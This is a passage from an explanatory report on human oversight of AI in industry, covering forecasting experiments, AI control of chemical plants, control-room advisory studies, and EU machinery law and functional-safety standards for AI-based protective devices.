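The language model's own changes to the formula followed a similar pattern. In a separate test without people, they raised the score from 0.626 to 0.761 when demand was trending upwards. When demand varied randomly around a steady average, the model sometimes treated the noise as a trend, as the planners had, and its changes lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.771.

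Baek and colleagues calculated the smallest share of people who must have done better by working with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone. The higher average for people with both kinds of advice does not prove that anyone did, because weak players might simply have copied the language model while strong ones ignored it. Suppose that 70% of people would score no more than 0.5 using the better of their own judgement and the AI, but only 30% score that low when working with the AI. Then at least 40% must have risen above 0.5 by working with it.

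The estimated minimums for the three products were 30%, 36% and 60%. These figures are uncertain because each group had only about 20 people, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from 12% to 58%. Chance differences between such small groups also tend to push the estimates upwards. The study used fast, inexpensive language models, and people might have less to add with a stronger model.

### How a better AI can lead to worse results

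A stronger model can also make people careless. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model, without experimental data, to show how this could happen. A worker sets up a job, an AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time checking and correcting the result. More checking makes each job more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer jobs.

Let *f* be the AI's failure rate, *u* the set-up time and *t* the checking time. The worker overlooks or fails to correct an error with probability e^(−*t*), so the expected number of successful jobs per unit of time is

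(1 − *f*·e^(−*t*)) / (*u* + *t*).

The worker chooses the *t* that maximises this number, but has to estimate *f*. In the model, *f* equals e^(−*αs*), where *s* is the scale of the AI and *α* is how effectively scale improves its performance on the task. Workers know *s* but may misjudge *α*. A worker who believes that *α* is three times its true value will estimate the failure rate as *f*³, so a true rate of 50% will seem to be 12.5%.

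The following figures apply the formula to an invented job with a set-up time of nine minutes.

| AI's success rate alone | Overconfident worker's estimate | Successful jobs per 1,000 minutes, accurate worker | Successful jobs per 1,000 minutes, overconfident worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 49% | 81 | 80 |
| 50% | 88% | 85 | 66 |
| 70% | 97% | 89 | 78 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 100 | 100 |

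When the AI improves from 20% to 50%, the overconfident worker's output falls from 80 jobs to 66, fewer than with no AI. This worker checks each job for about 15 seconds, while one with an accurate estimate checks for nearly two minutes. At 90%, even the worker with the accurate estimate stops checking, so overconfidence no longer matters.

Qi and Wang prove that such a dip occurs whenever workers overestimate the AI by a large enough factor. Underestimating it slows the gains from a better AI but never reverses them. The break-even rule for inspectors showed a different danger because it was based on checking habits staying the same.

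Qi and Wang give several reasons why workers may stay overconfident instead of quickly learning how often the AI is wrong. AI systems change often, and their performance varies between tasks. People who override an AI also rarely find out whether it was right. Demand forecasting is an exception, since sales figures show the error in both the original and the changed forecast. For other tasks, Qi and Wang suggest telling workers the AI's measured failure rates on work like their own.

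In the model, a failed job has no value but does no harm, so checking stops being worthwhile while the AI still fails one time in ten. If a failed job could injure somebody, the best checking time would be longer, and an overconfident worker could do far more damage than the table shows.

### Why accidents are harder to learn from

A company can tolerate planners whose large upward changes go in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, because the other changes may more than make up for the losses. It can also correct next month's forecast, and a packer can change a box in seconds. But if a decision to open a valve kills someone, later correct decisions cannot make up for it.

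Accidents are also too rare for overrides to be scored in the same way. Alibaba could compare hundreds of thousands of packages after two weeks. If operators have bypassed an interlock 300 times without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of bypasses). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 bypasses without an accident, and the result would apply only if conditions stayed the same, which they did not at Bayer.

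A drastic override is not good evidence in these cases that the person making it is well informed, either. The operator at Illiopolis took a step meant only for emergencies, probably because he was sure which reactor he was at. When planners are confident but wrong about a forecast, they and their managers can see the error in the sales figures a few weeks later.

Alibaba's solution does not transfer directly to safety devices. Alibaba could predict which packers would want a larger box and give them one, but a plant that predicts when operators will open a guard cannot let the press run with the guard open. The plant can instead use the prediction to decide which task to make safer first.

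## AI advisers in process control rooms

A control-room operator who doubts an AI system may have minutes to decide whether to override it, whereas a planner who changes a forecast usually has days to reconsider. In some plants, the AI now moves the valves itself.

Chemical plants have long had automatic controllers that hold a temperature or a level near its target. Newer systems do work that used to require an experienced operator. They rank alarms, diagnose faults, recommend settings, answer questions in plain language and sometimes adjust the process directly.

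Vendors are adding such functions quickly. In September 2026 the Texas company ControlRooms launched AI agents that learn how thousands of readings normally move together and flag departures from those patterns before conventional alarms sound, according to *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online). *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reports a similar move by Emerson, a large maker of control systems. These announcements describe what plants can buy without showing how well the products work.

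Like state-based alarm suppression, systems that learn what is normal can work poorly during a startup like the one at Kuraray. Many readings differ from normal production at once, and the training data may contain few startups. If the software ranks the one important alarm fortieth, a busy operator is unlikely to reach it.

### Where AI advises and where it controls

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses an AI system called COMPAS to advise operators in Marl and Antwerp. The system, which Evonik described in November 2026, helps them separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from very similar molecules. The plants' own records cover only a fraction of their possible states, so engineers simulated more than a million states and trained AI models to reproduce the results. A dashboard now recommends efficient settings within seconds, and the operator makes the final decision.

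In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Operators had previously used extra energy to keep a safety margin on product quality. Following the AI's recommendations narrows that margin, so a wrong one is more likely to spoil the product. But nobody has to take over from the AI, because it never controls the plant.

The Japanese oil company ENEOS lets AI control two units at its Kawasaki refinery. One extracts butadiene for synthetic rubber. The first test on this unit lasted two days, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). The AI has run the unit continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023). ENEOS (2024) reports that AI began controlling the second, a crude oil distillation unit, in January 2024.

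The crude oil unit has 930 sensors, and ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that running it takes a high level of skill and experience. The AI adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). An operator who overrode the AI would have to take over this work. Experienced operators are best able to do that, but ENEOS developed the system partly because it has fewer of them.

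### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Staff at another Japanese plant, in Yokkaichi, have described how they can take over from an AI. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the first test began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, and two valves have to keep the liquid inside at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers could not do this, so operators set the valves by hand.

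Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, automated the job with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those whose results score well. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three steps. The AI first learned on a simulator, then operators entered its recommended settings themselves, and finally engineers connected it to the valves. The second step is valuable because it lets a plant compare the AI's choices with its operators' before the AI has any control.

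The AI ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 and resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023. The AI used 40% less steam than manual control, and operators no longer had to enter settings. The companies observed no problems in nearly a year of operation. That is encouraging, but at 95% confidence, a year without problems is consistent with a true rate of up to three a year.

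If something goes wrong, staff can stop the AI and return to the normal control system, and the plant also has safety instrumentation. During the 35 days, operators nevertheless phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them nervous.

These operators could intervene but could not easily tell whether the AI's move was clever or faulty, much as the operator at Illiopolis could not tell whether a valve was locked or jammed. If returning to normal control is safe, a plant should let operators stop the AI first and phone afterwards, because a needless stop mainly wastes steam.

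Stopping the AI also gives operators back a difficult job. One staff member said that the AI operates both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. Operators who have not set the valves by hand for years may find it harder than they remember. The operators now feel comfortable leaving the column to the AI, but this may come from justified trust or from complacency.

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers again began with a simulator. They then introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric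 Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases.

These systems mainly optimise a process that is running normally. AI agents on trial at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, also detect abnormal situations and act on them for the operator, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations for Borouge* (2026). Honeywell, which makes the system, expects it to let each operator take on more responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants. Both changes would save labour, but they would also make it harder for an operator to notice that the AI is wrong and take over.

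### An AI adviser in a simulated emergency

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested AI advice on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and the analysis covers 87 of them. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with one more kind of support than the last:

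- an ordinary alarm display and paper procedures;
- rationalized alarms, with the less important ones filtered out;
- procedures on the screen instead of on paper;
- an AI that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and listed the recovery steps for the current situation.

Every participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the backup started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator was assumed to have fixed it.

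The fairest test of the AI compares the last two groups, which differed only in whether they had it. With the first two faults, the AI group reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and had fewer alarms. With the second fault, the AI group also adjusted the pump more accurately and had less severe outcomes. The AI made no detectable difference to the share of people who failed to control the fault, partly because nearly everyone succeeded with the easiest fault.

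In the alarm flood, the only statistically significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood.

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalized alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
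| Rationalized alarms, procedures on screen | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other, although both use the same data. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show which ranking is right. In both models, rationalizing the alarms appears to have helped, and the observed failure rates support this.

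The AI may have helped less in the flood because the operator still had to read its advice among the alarms and then carry it out. In the ethylene-plant simulator described earlier, automating the control actions reduced flaring, but cutting the number of alarms did not. When a fault develops quickly, carrying out the response may be a bigger problem than choosing it.

Participants who reported a higher workload and a poorer grasp of the situation made more errors. But Amazu and colleagues did not compare these ratings between the groups, so their analysis does not show whether the AI changed workload or awareness. People who have just lost control of a reactor may also rate their own awareness lower as a result.

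All three faults were in the plant, not in the AI's advice, so the experiment measures how much good advice helps. The AutoCAMS experiments remain the better guide to what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Predicting an operator's mistakes

Amazu and colleagues also asked whether data that a plant's control system already records could predict a failed response. Their best model used the number of alarms, the operator's response time, the alarms acknowledged and the displays opened, along with the types of fault and support. It classified 89.5% of responses correctly, compared with the 72% that would be correct if it predicted success every time.

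The model identified 78% of the failed responses and wrongly predicted failure for 6% of the successful ones. More than a quarter of responses in the experiment failed. If only 1 in 100 failed in a real plant, and the model worked equally well there, about 12% of its warnings would be right. A supervisor who received these warnings would soon face the same problem as an operator with an unreliable gas detector.

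The model may partly detect failures that have already begun, because its strongest predictor was the number of alarms during the whole scenario, and a reactor that is already out of control sets off more of them. How quickly the operator first reacted did not help predict the outcome. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to help, and the researchers plan to work on models that update over time.

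Such a warning could reasonably bring a second operator to the screen. This does little harm if the warning is false, and the first operator keeps control of the plant.

### Asking a chatbot about the factory

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4o with a conventional dashboard of charts and filters. Each of the 134 participants used one of the two tools online to examine the same simulated machine data, alarms and maintenance records. The participants were managers in manufacturing and related industries, so the results may not carry over to control-room operators.

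The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The other two required combining more information and had less clear-cut answers. Accuracy is the share of available points that people earned.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
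| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

People were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the easy task, but the time differences on the other two could be chance. Neither tool was reliably more accurate overall. People found the chatbot less demanding, though this advantage shrank after the first task. This may be because a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while a chatbot user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users may have caught up as they learned where to find things.

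GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably answer the hard questions better, but it would not necessarily help an operator decide what to ask. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted at least part of a task's text into the chat, whereas an operator in a control room has no written question to paste. At Milford Haven, an operator would have had to suspect the debutaniser before asking about it.

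Figliè and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to act on what they had learned, but did not test what people do when the chatbot is wrong. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to act on that information alone, but they were more willing if they could check it with another analytical tool. Wanting to check is sensible, but many AutoCAMS participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening the right readings. The researchers recommend combining the two tools, for example with a chatbot that directs the user to the relevant chart, which would at least put the evidence next to the answer.

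### Advice, veto or fixed limits

A plant can let AI advise, let it act unless the operator vetoes it, or let it act freely within fixed limits. The choice affects what an operator needs to override the AI soundly.

| | AI advises | AI acts unless vetoed | AI acts within limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to override | As long as the process allows | The delay before the AI acts | From the first sign of trouble until the process becomes unsafe |
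| What the operator must know | Whether the advice fits the readings | The same, before the delay ends | Whether the AI still has the process under control |
| Practice in normal work | Judging advice and operating the controls | Judging proposals | Watching |

When an operator is too busy to respond, advice has no effect, but an action subject to veto goes ahead. Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, *M* the cost of missing a right action and *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong one. If the operator does not respond, acting is better than waiting when

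(1 − *e*)·*M* > *e*·*W*.

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, letting it act unless vetoed makes sense as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. Opening Kuraray's emergency valve at high pressure easily meets this condition, because a needless opening only burns some gas. Restarting a reactor's feed after a shutdown probably doesn't, since waiting loses some output but a wrong restart could injure people. The same AI could therefore open the valve unless vetoed but need the operator's confirmation to restart the feed.

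A veto is also of little use if proposals arrive faster than the operator can check them. AutoCAMS students with a diagnosis-only aid took about 28 seconds to check the diagnosis and order a repair. At that speed, an operator who did nothing else could check 21 proposals in ten minutes. If the AI made 40 in that time during an upset, nearly half would go ahead unchecked. Lorenz and colleagues' earlier finding that people checked more carefully with a veto came from an experiment with one fault at a time. Amazu and colleagues and Figliè and colleagues tested only advice, so their results don't show how well a veto works in an alarm flood.

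Fixed limits make the AI's behaviour more predictable, but the designer has to limit the right quantity. Suppose 60 tonnes an hour flow into a column and 60 flow out, and the AI may change each flow by up to 5%. It could raise the inflow to 63 tonnes an hour and cut the outflow to 57, so the column would gain 6 tonnes an hour. If the column had room for 3 more tonnes, it would fill in half an hour with both flows within their limits. An operator who noticed after 20 minutes would have 10 minutes to respond.

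The level itself therefore needs a limit. At Yokkaichi, staff say that the AI works within 5% of the target level. A separate safety system should also measure the level with its own sensor, in case the AI gets a false reading, as the operators at Milford Haven did. (The next section covers the rules for AI that performs a safety function itself.)

The largest gap in the evidence is how repeated use of an AI adviser changes the people who use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. They propose measuring, among other things, a "skilling effect", which compares people who lose the algorithm after using it for a while with people who never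 had it. Control-room research needs this comparison because an operator who stops the AI is suddenly working without it.

The effect may differ between experienced operators and newcomers. EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence-based system for product inspection in manufacturing (ID3)* describes a German factory where AI reduced the number of parts workers had to inspect by hand. Experienced inspectors were expected to keep their skill, but newcomers might find it hard to learn. Similarly, an operator who joined the Yokkaichi team after 2022 may never have controlled the two valves during a disturbance.

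A plant could measure the skilling effect in a simulator by introducing the AI to different crews at different times and testing each crew without it. It could also have crews run the real process by hand when conditions are calm. If five crews at Yokkaichi each did this for one eight-hour shift a month, the AI would be off about 6% of the time, and the plant would lose about 6% of its steam savings. Nobody yet knows whether one shift a month is enough.

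## European law and safety standards on human oversight of AI in machines

The AI at Yokkaichi runs a column that has separate safety instrumentation. In other machines, the AI itself performs the safety function. Suppose an unfenced robot arm on the bracket line packs finished brackets into crates. A camera films the floor, a neural network detects people in the images, and the robot stops when anyone comes too close. If the network fails to detect someone, the robot keeps moving.

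European lawmakers changed the rules for such a camera in July 2026. The AI Act's duty of human oversight had been due to apply to it directly, but is now supposed to apply through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

### When the camera counts as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws (or is itself such a product) and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

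The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The robot's camera meets both conditions.

AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience or performance is not a safety component. But a seller cannot avoid that classification just by calling the product a performance tool. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an article by the law firm William Fry, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. By the same reasoning, software that shortens a robot's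 path would count if a fault could make the arm hit someone.

It is less clear whether the camera meets the second condition. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The Machinery Regulation does not define that phrase. It surely covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover one that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

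A frozen camera would still be on a second list, as a device for detecting people. Manufacturers of those devices may assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards, European standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. According to William Fry, a manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status under the draft guidelines by choosing self-assessment. The camera is therefore probably high-risk either way, unless the final guidelines differ.

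### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can do five things. The left-hand column summarises them from the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right-hand column applies each one to the camera.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the camera |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it may miss someone who is crouching behind a crate |
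| Stay aware of automation bias | Not treat a moving robot as proof that nobody is near |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell a stop for a person from a stop for a dirty lens |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Stop the robot when the camera reports a clear floor, or cancel a stop |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Press a stop button |

The fourth item covers both stopping the robot when the camera detects nobody, which moves it towards the safe state, and cancelling a stop, which moves it away from that state. Article 14 doesn't distinguish between the two, but it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the purpose of oversight under the article is to prevent or minimise risk. A manufacturer therefore has a good argument for leaving out a button that cancels stops.

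The company that uses the system has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, a rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. An overseer who can see that the camera is failing but is not allowed to halt production would not meet this standard.

### The rules in force in December 2026

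None of these duties binds the maker or user of the camera yet. The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products in the first group. Only a few of its articles apply to products in the second, and lawmakers have to write the requirements into the product law itself. The European Union moved machinery from the first group to the second, effective 27 July 2026.

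| Date | Rules for the camera |
| --- | --- |
| December 2026 | The Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no specific rules on AI oversight |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which includes rules on safety software and machine learning |
| By 2 August 2028 | The same regulation, with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems added |

The Commission has to write the additions for 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

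Article 26 is not on the list, so as the law stands, a factory will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee the camera, even after August 2028. General workplace safety law still applies, and the Machinery Regulation lets member states set rules to protect workers who use machines. But the regulation mostly governs how manufacturers design and build machines, so the new requirements may lead to a well-designed stop button without ensuring that anyone has the training or authority to use it.

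The move was a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Supporters wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. It describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

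Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the two-year gap. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but they argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Even during the gap, the camera's maker must show that the machine is safe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards exist.

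### What the Machinery Regulation adds

From January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will restrict overrides that make the camera less protective. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and a missing or failed part must stop the machine, as with the guard on the press. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once a person or device has given a stop command.

The regulation also restricts what learning systems can change. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor the operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. Suppose the camera stops the robot whenever a person comes within two metres, and workers often pass at 1.8 metres without harm. A learning system might calculate that 1.7 metres is enough, and an impatient supervisor might want to use that distance. The regulation would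 forbid both from making the change if it could be dangerous.

Designers must also ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations, and must avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration. A design that depends on somebody watching the camera's display all day would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Where appropriate, users must be able to test the safety functions, and a daily test with a dummy would fit this requirement well.

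The rules on records only partly address a complaint by Ståhl and Romani, who describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never applies the emergency brake. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why, because there is no record. For self-evolving machines, the European Union will require a record of the safety software's decisions to be kept for a year. But the record is only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law. The regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see it.

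### Why a stop cannot wait for approval

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers robots that share a space with people. One method it allows is to keep a minimum distance between the robot and a person so that the robot can stop before contact. This distance is the sum of how far each can travel before the robot stops, plus a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

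Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The camera and controller take 0.3 seconds to react, and the arm then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, slowing at a constant rate.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person walking | 1.6 × 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Robot before braking | 1 × 0.3 | 0.30 |
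| Robot while braking | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Margin | assumed | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.92 |

If the robot had to wait two seconds for a supervisor to confirm the stop, the robot and the person near it would come 5.2 metres closer. The required distance would grow from 1.9 metres to 7.1, more than many factory aisles allow. Reviewing this camera's decisions before they take effect is therefore not a safeguard.

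### How safety engineers deal with a network they cannot fully check

IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Robot safety functions often need roughly this reliability.

Testing alone can hardly demonstrate that the camera fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. To show this at 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of realistic testing without a dangerous failure. That is about 340 years for one camera, or more than three years for a hundred cameras running day and night. Retraining the camera's neural network could make the results obsolete.

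The standard therefore also relies on how engineers develop ordinary software. They write down what each part must do, review the code against that description and test it. A neural network learns to recognise people from examples, so no line of code defines a person, and a reviewer cannot read the code to check whether the network will recognise somebody kneeling in a dark coat. The 2010 edition contains little guidance on this problem. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but that entry covers software that works out how to recover from a failure, not a camera that detects people.

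IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries, and it has no special method for approving a neural network either. Plants must protect bypasses with keys or passwords, show operators when a bypass is active, and have other measures in place if the process keeps running during a bypass. They must normally also provide a manual way to trigger the protective action without going through the safety computer. The standard thus makes protection easy to trigger but hard to disable, unlike at Formosa Plastics, where an air hose made disabling it easy.

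ISO and the IEC addressed AI directly in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under existing safety standards. The second cannot fully meet those standards, but additional measures can make up for the shortfall. For the third, no adequate measures are known. The camera's network probably belongs in the second class. The report offers only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

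One measure in the technical report is to have a simpler function supervise the AI and keep the system within safe limits. On the bracket line, the AI camera could slow the robot or steer it away when someone is four metres off. A conventional laser scanner, with its own connection to the robot's safety controller, would stop the arm at the calculated distance regardless of the AI's output. The scanner would provide the protection, and the AI would save production time by preventing many of the stops.

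This works only if the AI cannot weaken the scanner. Suppose the scanner often stops the robot for passing pallets, so an engineer lets the AI switch the scanner off whenever it detects a pallet and no person on camera. If the AI misclassifies a person pushing a pallet as a pallet alone, nothing stops the robot. Because the AI can bypass the scanner, it has become part of the safety function. Letting the AI enlarge the protected area or slow the robot would not create this danger.

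The design may also affect the camera's legal status. If the scanner fully protects people by itself and the AI only reduces interruptions, the AI arguably serves performance alone and its failure endangers nobody, so it would not be a safety component under the new definition. This gives manufacturers a reason to choose the safer design. But a scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor may miss someone leaning in over a table. If the plant installs the camera to cover that gap, the camera also protects people, and this argument no longer applies.

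Cybersecurity agencies recommend a similar division of labour. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from other allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

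The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Their advice is not binding and covers far more than machine safety. For the camera, the failsafe matters more than the human overseer because the robot has well under a second to react.

### The dispute over mandatory oversight

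The first argument for requiring an override is that machines can fail in ways their designers cannot foresee. The second is that when a machine can injure people, a person with real authority over it should be held accountable for its use.

Critics reply that the law assigns people a task they cannot perform. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a more accurate system is harder to supervise, because people who trust it are less likely to notice its failures. If 20 people a day approach the robot and the camera misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss about one every 500 working days. No supervisor can stay attentive for those two years to catch an event that lasts a second.

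Making people aware of automation bias may not help much. Warnings about it did not protect many of the AutoCAMS students. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to raise awareness is difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning, but not whether an operator remembers it while working. The analysis also finds that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

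In a larger example, from cars, Kahn and colleagues describe how US regulators examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and other checks. Four months later the regulators opened a new investigation into the system and the update. The drivers had a steering wheel and brakes throughout, so they could already override the system.

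The second criticism is that a company can blame its appointed overseer after an accident, even if the overseer's task was hopeless. Oversight can also make everyone else less careful. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is checking it.

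Ståhl and Romani show that one can accept this criticism and still want the AI safeguards in binding law. They hold that responsibility for new risks belongs with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not with workers. This seems right for the camera. If a manager kept using it after it had failed a test, the manager should be answerable for the injury, not a supervisor who had 0.7 seconds to notice a person the camera had missed.

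The two sides partly have different overrides in mind. The first argument for oversight holds when the override stops the robot. A passer-by may notice that the camera has not reacted to a colleague in an unusual protective suit, and may reach the stop button in time. This will often fail, but a needless press loses only perhaps a minute of output.

It also holds for decisions that allow more time. A technician can test the camera every morning by walking a dummy past it. If the robot fails to stop, the technician can take the camera out of service before anyone gets hurt. The technician has clear evidence, time to think and a safe alternative, such as a fence. The test also produces a result that an inspector can check, so it is better for accountability than a supervisor's promise to stay alert.

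Neither argument supports a right to veto the camera's stops. Suppose a supervisor cancels stops that look needless, saving one minute each time, and is right in 199 cases out of 200. In the other, someone is standing where the supervisor cannot see them. The vetoes then save just over three hours of production for each time the robot moves towards a person it had stopped for. If false stops are that common, the plant should improve the camera or move the walkway. When a technician has to work close to the moving arm, the special operating mode described earlier provides replacement protection, which a veto does not.

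When the Commission carries Article 14 over into the Machinery Regulation, it has to settle whether "override or reverse" covers cancelling a stop as well as starting one. If it copies the words without making that distinction, a cautious manufacturer might add a cancel button just to comply.
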